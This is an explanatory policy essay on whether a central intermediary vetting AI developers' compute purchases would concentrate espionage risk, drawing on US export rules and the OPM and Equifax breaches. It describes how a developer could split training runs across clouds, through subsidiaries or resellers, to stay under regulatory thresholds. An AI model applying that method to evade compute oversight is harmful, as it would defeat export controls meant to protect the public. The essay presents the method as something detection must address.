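# Pooled or Dispersed: The Espionage Risk of Holding AI Developers' Customer Records in One Place

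## What compute providers record about AI developers, and what an intermediary would change

Companies that build large AI models need thousands of specialised chips to train and run them, and many rent this computing power, usually called compute, instead of owning the chips. The companies that rent it out are called compute providers, and most are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments want these providers to know who their largest customers are, much as banks have to. In most schemes, each provider checks its own customers. In another design, a single body, called a compute-vetting intermediary, would check customers for many providers and pass regulators only its conclusions. The intermediary would hold the identities of many AI developers and details of what they do with their chips, which a foreign intelligence service might well want to steal. Spies break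 into cloud companies too, so it is less clear whether this danger is greater than that of leaving the same records with many providers.

A developer might rent 500 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, from each of three clouds, A, B and C. Using several clouds is not unusual. Anthropic, for example, buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Somebody has to establish that the developer exists, who owns it and what it wants with 1,500 chips. A, B and C can each ask, which leaves three companies with a file on the developer, or they can send it to an intermediary that asks once for all three.

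### Why governments want the checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business verifies who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. The practice comes from banking, where governments imposed it to make money laundering and sanctions evasion harder. A bank must identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through holding companies.

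For compute, the main motive so far is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but an engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and use chips that nobody could ship to Shanghai without a licence. American officials worry that rented chips could train models useful for weapons design or cyber-espionage.

Another motive, unrelated to China, is to find out who is training the most powerful models, wherever they are. A government can do this by asking compute providers.

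### What a check would collect

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the case for KYC checks on compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). In their scheme a provider would gather:

- the customer's incorporation papers and the names of its directors
- its beneficial owners, with their dates of birth and identity numbers
- the purpose for which it wants the compute
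- its patterns of usage.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to combat hacking, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers by name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). If a foreign customer used the service to train a large AI model of a kind that could help hackers, the cloud company would also have had to tell Commerce that the training run existed.

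Cloud providers already hold some of this information, because they cannot bill a customer without a name, a means of payment and a count of chips and hours. KYC would mostly add ownership documents and the customer's stated purpose. Workload details are the records of how a customer uses compute (chip type, chip-hours, cluster size, dates, purpose). They are separate from the identity file because they change every day, while the identity file rarely changes. Neither proposal puts a developer's code, training data or finished model in the file. Those are stored on the same clouds, but a thief would have to steal them separately.

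Commerce based its 2024 proposal on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, to address foreign hackers who rent American servers. Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023, which added the reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after returning to office and before Commerce had issued a final rule, so the training reports lost their legal basis. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could in principle have finished the customer-identification half of the proposal, but it appears never to have done so.

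### The rule in force since November 2026

Until last month, American export law barely applied to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and interprets the new rule as considerably narrowing the old position but not entirely overturning it.

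The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipping chips by logging in to chips in third countries.

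The rule requires companies to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre abroad takes on such a customer after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of online shops and social networks.

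*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is small by the standards of the field. Biden's 2023 order set its interim threshold for training reports at a cluster able to do 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

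The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in China or the other listed places. The targets are Chinese customers, but a provider cannot tell which of its customers has a Chinese parent without looking into the ownership of all the large ones. Not looking is legally risky, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable and covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. An American or French developer that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia should therefore expect questions about its ownership too.

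To comply with the rule, a data centre operator has to trace the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent and add up the chips it supplies to the customers concerned, which requires knowing their types and quantities. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption for recommender systems also has to know what a customer is running, so a rule about ownership leads it to collect workload details too.

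Companies hold most of these records. American export regulations have long required firms to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks, and BIS has also amended the record-keeping part of the regulations. BIS receives licence applications and reports on some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It sees a high risk of diversion in these five countries, and chips for American-owned companies there are exempt from a new licence requirement only if the exporter reports them. BIS's summary of the rule gives no indication of a central register of compute customers. Copies of customer records may still spread between companies, because an exporter that ships chips to a data centre has to judge who will rent them, and the simplest way to do so is to ask the data centre for its customer list.

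In January 2026, BIS published conditions in the Federal Register for licensing certain chip exports to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must run rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A Chinese company could therefore hold some of the customer records.

The new BIS rule applies when chips leave the United States or change hands or uses abroad, so it seems not to cover a developer that rents chips in Virginia. Its requirements depend on the nationality of owners, and nobody has to report a training run just because the model is large. Members of Congress introduced a bill on the same general subject, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026, but the duties now in force come from the BIS rule.

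### Splitting a project among providers

Even if every provider can check its own customers, an intermediary would be useful because a developer can divide a large project among providers so that none of them sees the whole. An intermediary would also save the developer some paperwork, but that is a weak reason to want one.

Suppose the developer with 500 chips at each of three clouds has a Chinese parent, and the clouds are in Southeast Asia and have no other Chinese customers. Each cloud supplies it with about 7.9 million units of processing performance, well below the 12 million threshold, but together they supply 23.7 million, almost twice the threshold. BIS partly anticipated this. According to Morrison Foerster, processing performance is totaled across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That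 covers one operator who spreads a customer over several of its own sites, but not normally three rival clouds. If the customer itself connected them for one job, a lawyer could argue that they had become linked, but none of the clouds would have any way of knowing about the others unless the customer told it.

In banking, splitting up transactions to stay below a reporting threshold is called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers deposit $9,000 at a time. A bank can spot this pattern in its own accounts, but has a much harder time when the deposits are spread across several banks.

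Splitting compute between providers is harder than splitting cash, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over links far faster than those between different companies' data centres. This is the main argument against worrying about such splitting, but the obstacle has shrunk. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its DiLoCo method let eight groups of chips train a language model together while communicating 500 times less than usual. A developer can also do without fast links by training for a month at provider A, copying the half-trained model to provider B, and continuing there. This is slower than using all the chips at once, but it evades any threshold that counts the total work done at one provider. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, could be split into three pieces of 4 × 10^25, each below it.

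Detecting that a developer has split its usage across providers A, B and C requires knowing both that the customers are the same and how much they use in total. The link between them can be hard to identify, since a developer that wants to hide would rent from A in its own name, from B through a subsidiary and from C through a reseller. Without ownership files, these would look like three unrelated customers. Usage totals are also needed, because it is ordinary for one owner to have three accounts.

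An intermediary that catches more split projects must also store more records on customers no one suspects, because the pieces of a split project fall below the threshold. To catch a three-way split of 12 million units, it would need providers to hand over records on every customer above 4 million, or about 250 H100s. For a ten-way split, the figure falls to about 76 H100s, and the records would cover many start-ups and university groups.

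### Who could keep the records

There are three obvious arrangements. Each provider can keep the records on its own customers. A single intermediary can keep them for all the providers. Or the regulator can keep them, as the US Treasury does with the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions.

In the three-cloud example, suppose A, B and C each run their own checks. All three then hold the developer's incorporation papers and its owners' identity numbers. These records are replicated, meaning that several custodians each hold a full copy, so a thief needs to steal from only one of them, presumably the one with the worst security. The workload details are partitioned, meaning that each custodian holds a different part. A has a record of the 500 chips the developer uses there but not of the chips it uses at B and C, so a thief would have to steal from all three clouds to learn that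 the developer is using 1,500 chips.

So leaving the records with cloud providers gives a spy more places to steal the identity file, but each provider holds only part of the record of what the developer is doing.

An intermediary would pool the records in one custodian's systems, together with those of many other customers. A regulator that kept the files itself would also pool them, but the pool would belong to a government.

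| Arrangement | What cloud B holds | What the central body holds | What one successful theft could yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each provider keeps its own | The developer's full identity file; usage of 500 chips | Nothing | From B: the identity file and a third of the usage, plus the same sort of records on B's other customers |
| An intermediary keeps them | Billing records and usage of 500 chips; perhaps a copy of the identity file | The identity file; usage of all 1,500 chips | From the intermediary: everything on this developer and on every other developer it has checked |
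| The regulator keeps them | As with an intermediary | As with an intermediary | The same, taken from a government system |

The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests. A very large cloud company may serve a good share of the world's AI developers, so it already has its own pool of customer records. If a developer rents from only one cloud, its rental records are all with that provider and there is nothing to partition. Current American law mostly follows the first row, but each licence application adds to a collection at BIS that is concentrated on the customers the government finds most interesting.

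An intermediary would not eliminate the clouds' copies. B would still need the developer's name, payment details and chip-hours for billing. It could stop holding passport numbers and ownership charts only if the law let it rely on the intermediary's assurance and excused it from keeping its own evidence. Under current export regulations, a data centre that discarded its evidence would be taking a considerable risk. Adding an intermediary under today's rules would therefore probably create a fourth copy of the identity file, giving the hackers whom critics of KYC already worry about another target.

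### How far anyone has designed an intermediary

No government or research group seems to have published a specification for a single compute-vetting intermediary that lists what data it would store, for how long, and who could see it.

One looser alternative to a central store is for providers to share information directly. American banks have had legal protection since 2001 to tell one another about suspected money launderers. Under a similar arrangement, provider A could ask provider B whether they have the same customer. But A has to suspect something before it asks, and a project split carefully between providers gives it no reason to.

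The other is an option in Commerce's 2024 proposal. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identification requirements, and membership of a consortium for sharing and analysing data in ways that protect privacy would have counted in its favour. Such a consortium might have grown into an intermediary. Commerce left largely open who would run it and which records, if any, it would keep in one place. Nobody had to decide these questions because the rule went no further than the proposal.

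How much there would be to steal depends on decisions that are still open. An intermediary that only verified identities could check a customer's papers, issue a certificate and destroy the papers the same week, keeping little except a list of names. One that also looked for projects split across providers would need usage figures from every provider, matched to owners and updated for as long as customers keep renting. It would have to keep those figures for at least as long as the longest training run it hoped to catch, which could be a year or more if a developer moved patiently from cloud to cloud.

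## The OPM breach: background-check files taken from one agency

The US government has already run something close to an intermediary, with records on people instead of companies. Until 2019 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human-resources agency, investigated the backgrounds of job applicants and contractors for most other agencies and kept the files. In 2014 and 2015 hackers, probably working for China, copied records on about 22 million people. Opponents of central databases often cite the breach, with good reason, but it does not isolate the risk of keeping records in one place. The hackers got into OPM with an outside firm's login, and two such firms had data stolen too.

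### What a clearance file contains

Applicants for a US security clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which runs to more than 100 pages. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, background forms cover an applicant's homes, schools and jobs, relatives and close friends, foreign travel and acquaintances abroad, treatment for mental illness, illegal drug use, and criminal and financial history. Investigators also interview employers, friends and neighbours, and some files include information from those interviews. According to IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM Hack*, James Comey, then FBI director, said his own form listed every address since he was 18, all his family, and any foreigner with whom he had had substantial contact.

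Lying on the form is a crime, so applicants write down things they may have told nobody else. Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor owes $60,000 and has a cousin in Shanghai. A Chinese intelligence officer who reads the form learns that the engineer has a clearance, needs money and has a relative within reach of the Chinese police. The form also exposes the people it names. A Chinese professor whom an American diplomat lists as a friend may have to explain the friendship. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency (NSA), who called the files a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service.

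### How the intruders got the files

The main account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012, which investigators worked out from malware they found in 2015. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) cites a committee staffer as saying that nobody knows what the intruders touched during about the next 17 months, because OPM kept too few logs of activity on its network.

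On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The intruder was taking manuals and other technical documents about the systems that held the background-check files. The documents contained hardly any personal data, but a witness told the committee that they would show an attacker how the systems fitted together and might include the names of accounts and machines.

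OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder, whom the committee's staff called Hacker X1, to gather intelligence. They stopped watching after X1 installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations. On 27 May OPM threw X1 out in an operation it called the "Big Bang". Krebs on Security (2016), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, retells this part of the committee's findings in detail.

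Another intruder, whom the staff called Hacker X2, had already logged in on 7 May with the credentials of KeyPoint, a firm that did background checks for OPM. X2 had installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. OPM did not notice, and the Big Bang left the backdoor in place. In June X2 connected to important servers that supported background checks and probably reached OPM's mainframe.

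X2 began copying the background files on 3 July, 37 days after the Big Bang, and continued into August, according to a government timeline that FCW obtained for *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). On 9 July, six days after the copying began, the New York Times revealed X1's earlier break-in. OPM acknowledged that month that documents had left its network but said that no personally identifiable information had been taken. That was nearly true of X1, who had taken the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors, but not of X2, who was already copying the background files.

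In October X2 moved to an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and it copied them on 15 December. It copied fingerprint records on or around 26 March 2015. In mid-April, about eleven months after X2 got in, a contractor on OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org, a website registered a year earlier in the name of Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America.

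| When | Where the data was | What the intruders took | People affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By spring 2014 | OPM | Manuals and system documents, and possibly more | Some contractors |
| July–August 2014 | OPM | Background-check files | 21.5 million |
| December 2014 | Interior Department data centre | Personnel records | 4.2 million |
| March 2015 | OPM | Fingerprints | 5.6 million |

These figures overlap. About 3.6 million people were in both the background files and the personnel records, and another 600,000 were only in the personnel records, for a total of 22.1 million. The 5.6 million people whose fingerprints were taken are already counted in the 21.5 million. OPM's first estimate for fingerprints was 1.1 million, as Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reported that July. OPM raised this to 5.6 million in September.

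The official total of 21.5 million includes only people whose Social Security numbers the thieves took. Of these, 19.7 million were applicants, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. OPM left out parents, friends and foreign acquaintances whose names and addresses appeared on an applicant's form without a Social Security number. Some of those people would interest a foreign intelligence service, so the total understates what the thieves learned.

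### Which failures mattered

OPM's worst mistake was probably its login policy. According to Nextgov, 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's networks, although federal rules had long required a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. X2 got in with only a contractor's password. The committee's staff concluded that a second factor for remote logins, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have cut off X2's continued access. That may overstate the benefit a little, because an intruder with a backdoor can skip the login page. A second factor would have helped most on 7 May 2014, before X2 had installed a backdoor.

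Poor logging made the breach harder to investigate, though it didn't let the attackers in. OPM couldn't determine what they had taken before March 2014, when it improved its monitoring. Even the improved monitoring missed X2's malware two months later. When OPM evicted X1, it believed it had dealt with the whole problem. Better records of who was on the network might have corrected that belief.

The Register (2016) reports that inspectors had been warning OPM about its security since 2005. A 2014 audit by OPM's inspector general found that the agency had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Catching Up on the OPM Breach* (2015). The auditors couldn't tell whether OPM had a programme to scan for vulnerabilities.

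The inspector general also found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorisation, the formal sign-off that a system is safe enough to run, and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, refused. She said at a June 2015 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), that a shutdown would have left retirees unpaid and stopped the government from issuing new clearances.

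Archuleta also told the hearing that encrypting the files would not have stopped this theft. The intruders had stolen the accounts of privileged users, and a system that decrypts files for its administrators will also decrypt them for anyone logged in as an administrator. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, because encryption protects a stolen disk much better than it protects a database in daily use.

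Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked why files on people who were not under investigation were on the network. OPM considered it highly likely that the theft covered anyone who had gone through a background check since 2000. Moving finished cases offline would have been inconvenient, since clearances come up for renewal and people change agencies, but X2 could then have copied only the recent files, even if every other defence had failed.

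The role of funding is harder to judge. The committee's spending tables show OPM spending $7 million a year on cybersecurity in fiscal years 2013 through 2015, or about 33 cents a year for each of the 21.5 million people. In 2015 that was the lowest total of any agency in the table; the Department of Agriculture spent $83 million. But Archuleta told the June hearing that OPM had put nearly $70 million into new security controls over 2014 and 2015, so the two figures must count different things. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) also cautions that bigger budgets had not stopped breaches elsewhere in government. OPM's neglect of a smart-card requirement for years looks more like a failure of management than of funding, and the committee's staff saw it that way too.

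The committee's Democrats did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Elijah Cummings, released a separate memo, summarised in House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). He argued that the Republicans had neglected the contractors and been unfair to Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose new security tools had found the intruders when no intelligence agency had. A vendor called CyTech had said it discovered the breach during a sales demonstration on 21 April 2015, but House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) had already presented evidence that OPM found it five or six days earlier. The committee's own timeline supports this, since it has OPM reporting the suspicious traffic on 15 April.

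The two parties' accounts of the login are compatible. KeyPoint lost control of a password, and OPM let a password alone open the door.

### The contractors

OPM paid private firms to do most of the investigating, such as interviewing neighbours and checking records, and these firms had their own files. The largest was US Investigations Services (USIS), which by most accounts handled nearly half of the work.

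USIS reported in August 2014 that hackers had broken in. Early estimates were that the breach affected at least 25,000 Homeland Security employees. Cummings said that year that the company's security appeared inferior to that of federal agencies, according to The Washington Times (2014). USIS replied that hackers had also hit agencies and other large contractors. In June 2015, on the Monday night before its chief information officer was due to testify, USIS told Cummings that the breach had also affected immigration agencies, intelligence agencies and the Capitol Police, seven months after he had asked.

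According to Tripwire's *The OPM Breach*, OPM ended its contracts with USIS, which laid off 2,500 employees. KeyPoint took over much of the work, but X2 had already used a KeyPoint login in May, and intruders had put malware on a KeyPoint web server on 5 June. In December 2014, OPM began warning some 48,000 federal employees that a breach at KeyPoint might have exposed their data, though OPM said it had no conclusive evidence of a theft.

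The thieves got into both contractors and OPM itself, so dispersal did not keep them out. Some of the information the contractors' investigators collected also ended up at OPM, so the contractors' files were partly replicated, like the identity files that several cloud providers hold on one developer.

The two contractor breaches were far smaller, though, exposing roughly 73,000 people between them, about one for every 300 whose background data was taken from OPM. This comparison makes the contractors look somewhat safer than they were. Cummings complained that KeyPoint had lacked the logs to show how much data was stolen, so its figure could be too low. And a firm that handled nearly half of the country's background checks could have lost millions of files if it had kept them as long as OPM did. Which records the contractors kept, and for how long, probably mattered as much as the number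 of contractors.

The contractors also had logins to OPM, which turned out to be more valuable to the intruders than the contractors' files. An agency that pools records still has to let outsiders in to deliver and consult them, and intruders can steal a password from any of these outsiders. The personnel records were in a separate building, an Interior Department data centre, but X2 reached it through a network link from OPM.

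### How firm is the attribution to China?

American officials have blamed China for the theft since 2015, mostly in private. The committee's staff named hacker groups but no country. They wrote that the Axiom Group likely carried out the intrusion OPM discovered in March 2014, and that a group called Deep Panda likely carried out the ones it discovered in April 2015. Federal News Network reported that the staff based this on malware and on similarities to other attacks publicly linked to the same groups. Security companies have tied both groups to China. Chaffetz would say only that the attack came from overseas.

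The staff also thought the two intrusions "appear to be connected and possibly coordinated", as quoted in Associated Press' *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016). OPM had called them unrelated. The evidence for a connection is that the intrusions had the same target, were similarly sophisticated and happened close together. This suggests a link, but it would also fit two separate teams that wanted the same thing.

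The Obama administration chose not to accuse China formally, according to CCDCOE's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, a summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre in Estonia. Donald Trump and his national security adviser, John Bolton, later accused China openly. In 2017 the FBI arrested a Chinese man and accused him of conspiring to use malware found in the OPM intrusion. The charges concerned attacks on private companies, so the case did not address who breached OPM.

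China has always denied responsibility. In December 2015 its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the case had turned out to be criminal, not state-sponsored. The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that China had arrested some hackers over the breach. But criminals who steal Social Security numbers normally sell them, and no large sale of these files seems to have come to light. The thieves also took technical manuals first and then spent months on clearance files, which fits state espionage much better than fraud.

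The attribution is therefore probably right, but the public evidence for it is weaker than officials' confidence suggests, since malware can pass from one group to another. American agencies may well have evidence from intercepts or human sources that would settle the question, but they have not released it.

### Who was missing from the files

The CIA conducts its own background checks and does not send the files to OPM, so the thieves did not get them. But CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats, and the host government knows who works at an embassy because it issues the visas. China could compare the list of Americans at the Beijing embassy with OPM's files. A supposed State Department employee who did not appear in those files might work for the CIA.

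This is an example of linkage value, meaning what a thief can learn from records only by combining them. A thief can identify spies by looking for people on the embassy's staff list who are missing from the stolen files, though neither source identifies them by itself.

A missing file is stronger evidence that someone is an intelligence officer when the stolen collection is more complete. In a hypothetical embassy with 200 American staff, 20 are intelligence officers with no OPM file and 180 are real diplomats. If the thief has files on 95 percent of the diplomats, nine are missing by accident, and the list of staff without files has 29 names. Twenty of the 29, or 69 percent, are intelligence officers, compared with 10 percent of the embassy as a whole. If the thief instead robbed a contractor with files on only half of the diplomats, the list would have 110 names and 18 percent would be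 intelligence officers, too few to justify following everyone on it.

So a complete pool reveals much more than a partial one about people who are not in it. The CIA kept its records separate from everyone else's, which protected the contents of its files but made its officers stand out because they were missing from OPM's database. To avoid this, the CIA would have had to add convincing false files to the database, or the government would have had to leave out many genuine diplomats.

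Some genuine diplomats may have had no background file at OPM, because the State Department has its own security bureau that investigates many of the department's employees. The personnel records stolen in December 2014 might have filled some of these gaps.

### Evidence that China used the files

In public testimony to a Senate committee in September 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the breach had very serious implications, including the potential for identifying people under cover. He also said the intelligence agencies did not know specifically whose records the thieves had taken, and he did not say that China had exposed anyone.

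The reports of actual withdrawals come from unnamed officials. In a Washington Post story reprinted as HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, current and former officials said that the CIA had pulled a number of officers from the embassy as a precaution. The CIA declined to comment. CNN (2015) cited its own official as saying that the United States was pulling spies from China because of the breach, and reported that NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency staff were also at risk. The withdrawals are fairly credible because two news organisations with separate access to officials reported them. But they are evidence only of what the CIA feared, since a precautionary withdrawal would have made sense even if nobody in Beijing had yet opened the files.

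Two officials told the Los Angeles Times that foreign services had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover officers abroad. Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies* repeats the claim. The officials attributed the compromise to several stolen databases used together, including airline and medical insurance records, so it's impossible to say how much OPM's files contributed.

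The most detailed account is Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, for which Zach Dorfman interviewed more than three dozen current and former officials. Three former officials told him that Chinese agents had been identifying undercover CIA personnel in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as those personnel cleared passport control. Officials suspected that China was searching through stolen data, including OPM's.

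The background files that X2 copied in July 2014 cannot explain how the exposures began, because the CIA had noticed the pattern around 2013, but they could have made later exposures easier. An earlier theft from OPM is possible, since intruders were in the network from 2012 and the logs are missing, but there is no positive evidence for one. Dorfman's sources also described a Chinese programme that had been collecting flight and passenger records since about 2010, which seems a simpler explanation for the first cases.

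Douglas Wise, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2014 to 2016, told Foreign Policy on the record that the intelligence agencies had assessed the damage and changed how they screened applicants. They worried that China now knew what American investigators look for and could prepare its own agents to pass. Some officials feared that the intruders had altered files as well as copied them. Krebs on Security raised the possibility in 2016 that someone with this much access might have granted clearances to people who should not have had them. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

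It is therefore well established that the theft forced American agencies to change their behaviour, and the CIA probably lost some postings in Beijing as a result. No public evidence shows that OPM's files alone exposed any particular officer, but any such evidence would be secret, so we can infer little from its absence.

### Where the files went afterwards

OPM offered the victims credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, which Congress later extended through fiscal year 2026. This was a sensible response to fraud but of little use against a foreign intelligence service, which could keep using the data because people cannot change their fingerprints or relatives. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off".

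The government also changed which agency held the files. In 2016 it put the Defense Department in charge of building and running the computer systems for background checks, and a new National Background Investigations Bureau took charge of the investigations. In 2019 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, took over the work, as The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* recounts. Moving the files to an agency whose main business is security was a reasonable response to the failure at OPM, but it did not disperse them.

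If anything, the pooled records are used more now. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports that DCSA conducts around 2 million background investigations a year and serves most of the government. Its new system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is meant to cover most federal agencies and over 13,000 outside organisations. It will also support continuous vetting, in which computers continually check cleared employees against other databases instead of waiting for the next renewal. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, these checks, running on older systems, produced more than 100,000 alerts, up from about 30,000 a quarter two years before.

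NBIS was supposed to be fully operational in 2019. The Defense Department missed that deadline and several later ones, paused the programme in early 2024, and gave up on building an entirely new system. GAO reported that by September 2025 the department planned to modernise the old systems and move the vetting data to the cloud. That migration was under way in February 2026. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems through fiscal year 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031.

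It now aims to finish the modernisation by the end of fiscal year 2027 and retire the old infrastructure in 2028. GAO has found that the cost estimate is reliable but the schedule is not, and has also recommended improving the system's cybersecurity. More than a decade after the theft, the government is still paying to run old vetting systems while it works on their replacement.

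## The Equifax breach: credit files taken from one of three bureaus

In 2017, two years after OPM found intruders in its network, hackers copied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of more than 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau. US prosecutors later charged four members of China's military with the theft. Two other bureaus hold much the same information, but their security, however good, did not protect the people whose details Equifax lost. The thieves seem not to have reached Equifax's main credit database, though people often say they took credit files. Besides the identity details, they took documents from a small number of people who were disputing something in their files.

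### What a credit bureau holds

A credit bureau collects records of how people repay their debts and sells them to lenders. When somebody applies for a car loan, the lender buys a report, sees that the applicant missed two credit-card payments last year, and sets the interest rate accordingly. Landlords, insurers and employers also use the information, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), one of the main official accounts of the breach. Bureaus also sell identity checks. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, used Equifax to confirm that people asking for old tax returns were the ones who had filed them.

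Credit files do not cover income or assets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2017) explains, and credit reports generally may not include medical history, religion or political preference. Equifax does get income data from employers, but for a separate service that verifies people's pay.

The people in these files didn't sign up for them. *Equifax Hack*, from the left-leaning think tank Demos, notes that Americans have no right to opt out or to stop doing business with Equifax. Even if they stop borrowing, a missed payment stays on file for about seven years.

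The three largest American credit bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The law does not oblige lenders to report to any of them, and files differ somewhat between bureaus, but most big lenders report to all three. A thief can therefore get most of the same records by robbing any one of them. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives after the Equifax breach, one member recalled that Experian had also suffered a major cyberattack about two years before. Hackers in that attack took data on some 15 million people who had applied for service from T-Mobile, a phone company.

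Social Security numbers are even more widely replicated than debts. Employers, hospitals, insurers and OPM all keep them.

### How the thieves got in

Equifax ran a website, the dispute portal, where people could upload documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. It had built the portal with Apache Struts, a free and widely used toolkit for web applications. On 7 March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, announced a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server. US-CERT, the federal team that had alerted OPM to its intruder in 2014, warned about the flaw the next day.

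GAO used Equifax's documents and interviews with its staff to reconstruct what followed. Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have patched the portal never received it. A week after the warning, the company scanned its network for the flaw but did not find it in the portal.

On 10 March, unidentified individuals scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw, broke into the portal and confirmed that they could run commands there, but they took no data. Equifax described this as separate from the theft, which began on 13 May, so more than one group may have used the same flaw.

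The portal was connected to three databases. While searching for sensitive data, the intruders found unencrypted usernames and passwords that let them into 48 more databases unrelated to disputes. Equifax had set no limit on queries, so the intruders could run about 9,000, far more than normal business would have needed. They then sent the results out in small pieces over encrypted web connections.

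Equifax had a device for inspecting this kind of traffic, but it could read encrypted connections only with a valid digital certificate, and the certificate had expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, says Equifax failed to renew it for 19 months. Either way, the device missed the whole theft. On 29 July an administrator installed a new certificate, the inspections resumed, and signs of an intrusion appeared. Equifax took the portal offline the next day and told the public about the breach on 7 September.

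The intruders copied data for about 76 days, much less time than the OPM intrusion lasted. They also left Equifax's logs intact, so investigators could work out which commands they had run. The figures for what Equifax lost are therefore probably more reliable than OPM's.

The House Oversight Committee staff called the breach entirely preventable, which is hard to dispute, since installing the patch would have closed this route. They also blamed the company's aggressive growth and accumulation of data, which had left it with a complex set of old, custom-built systems. Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 on systems that monitored important parts of the business. Adding data made the collection more valuable and harder to defend. A compute-vetting intermediary that took on one cloud company after another, each with its own record formats, could have the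 same problem.

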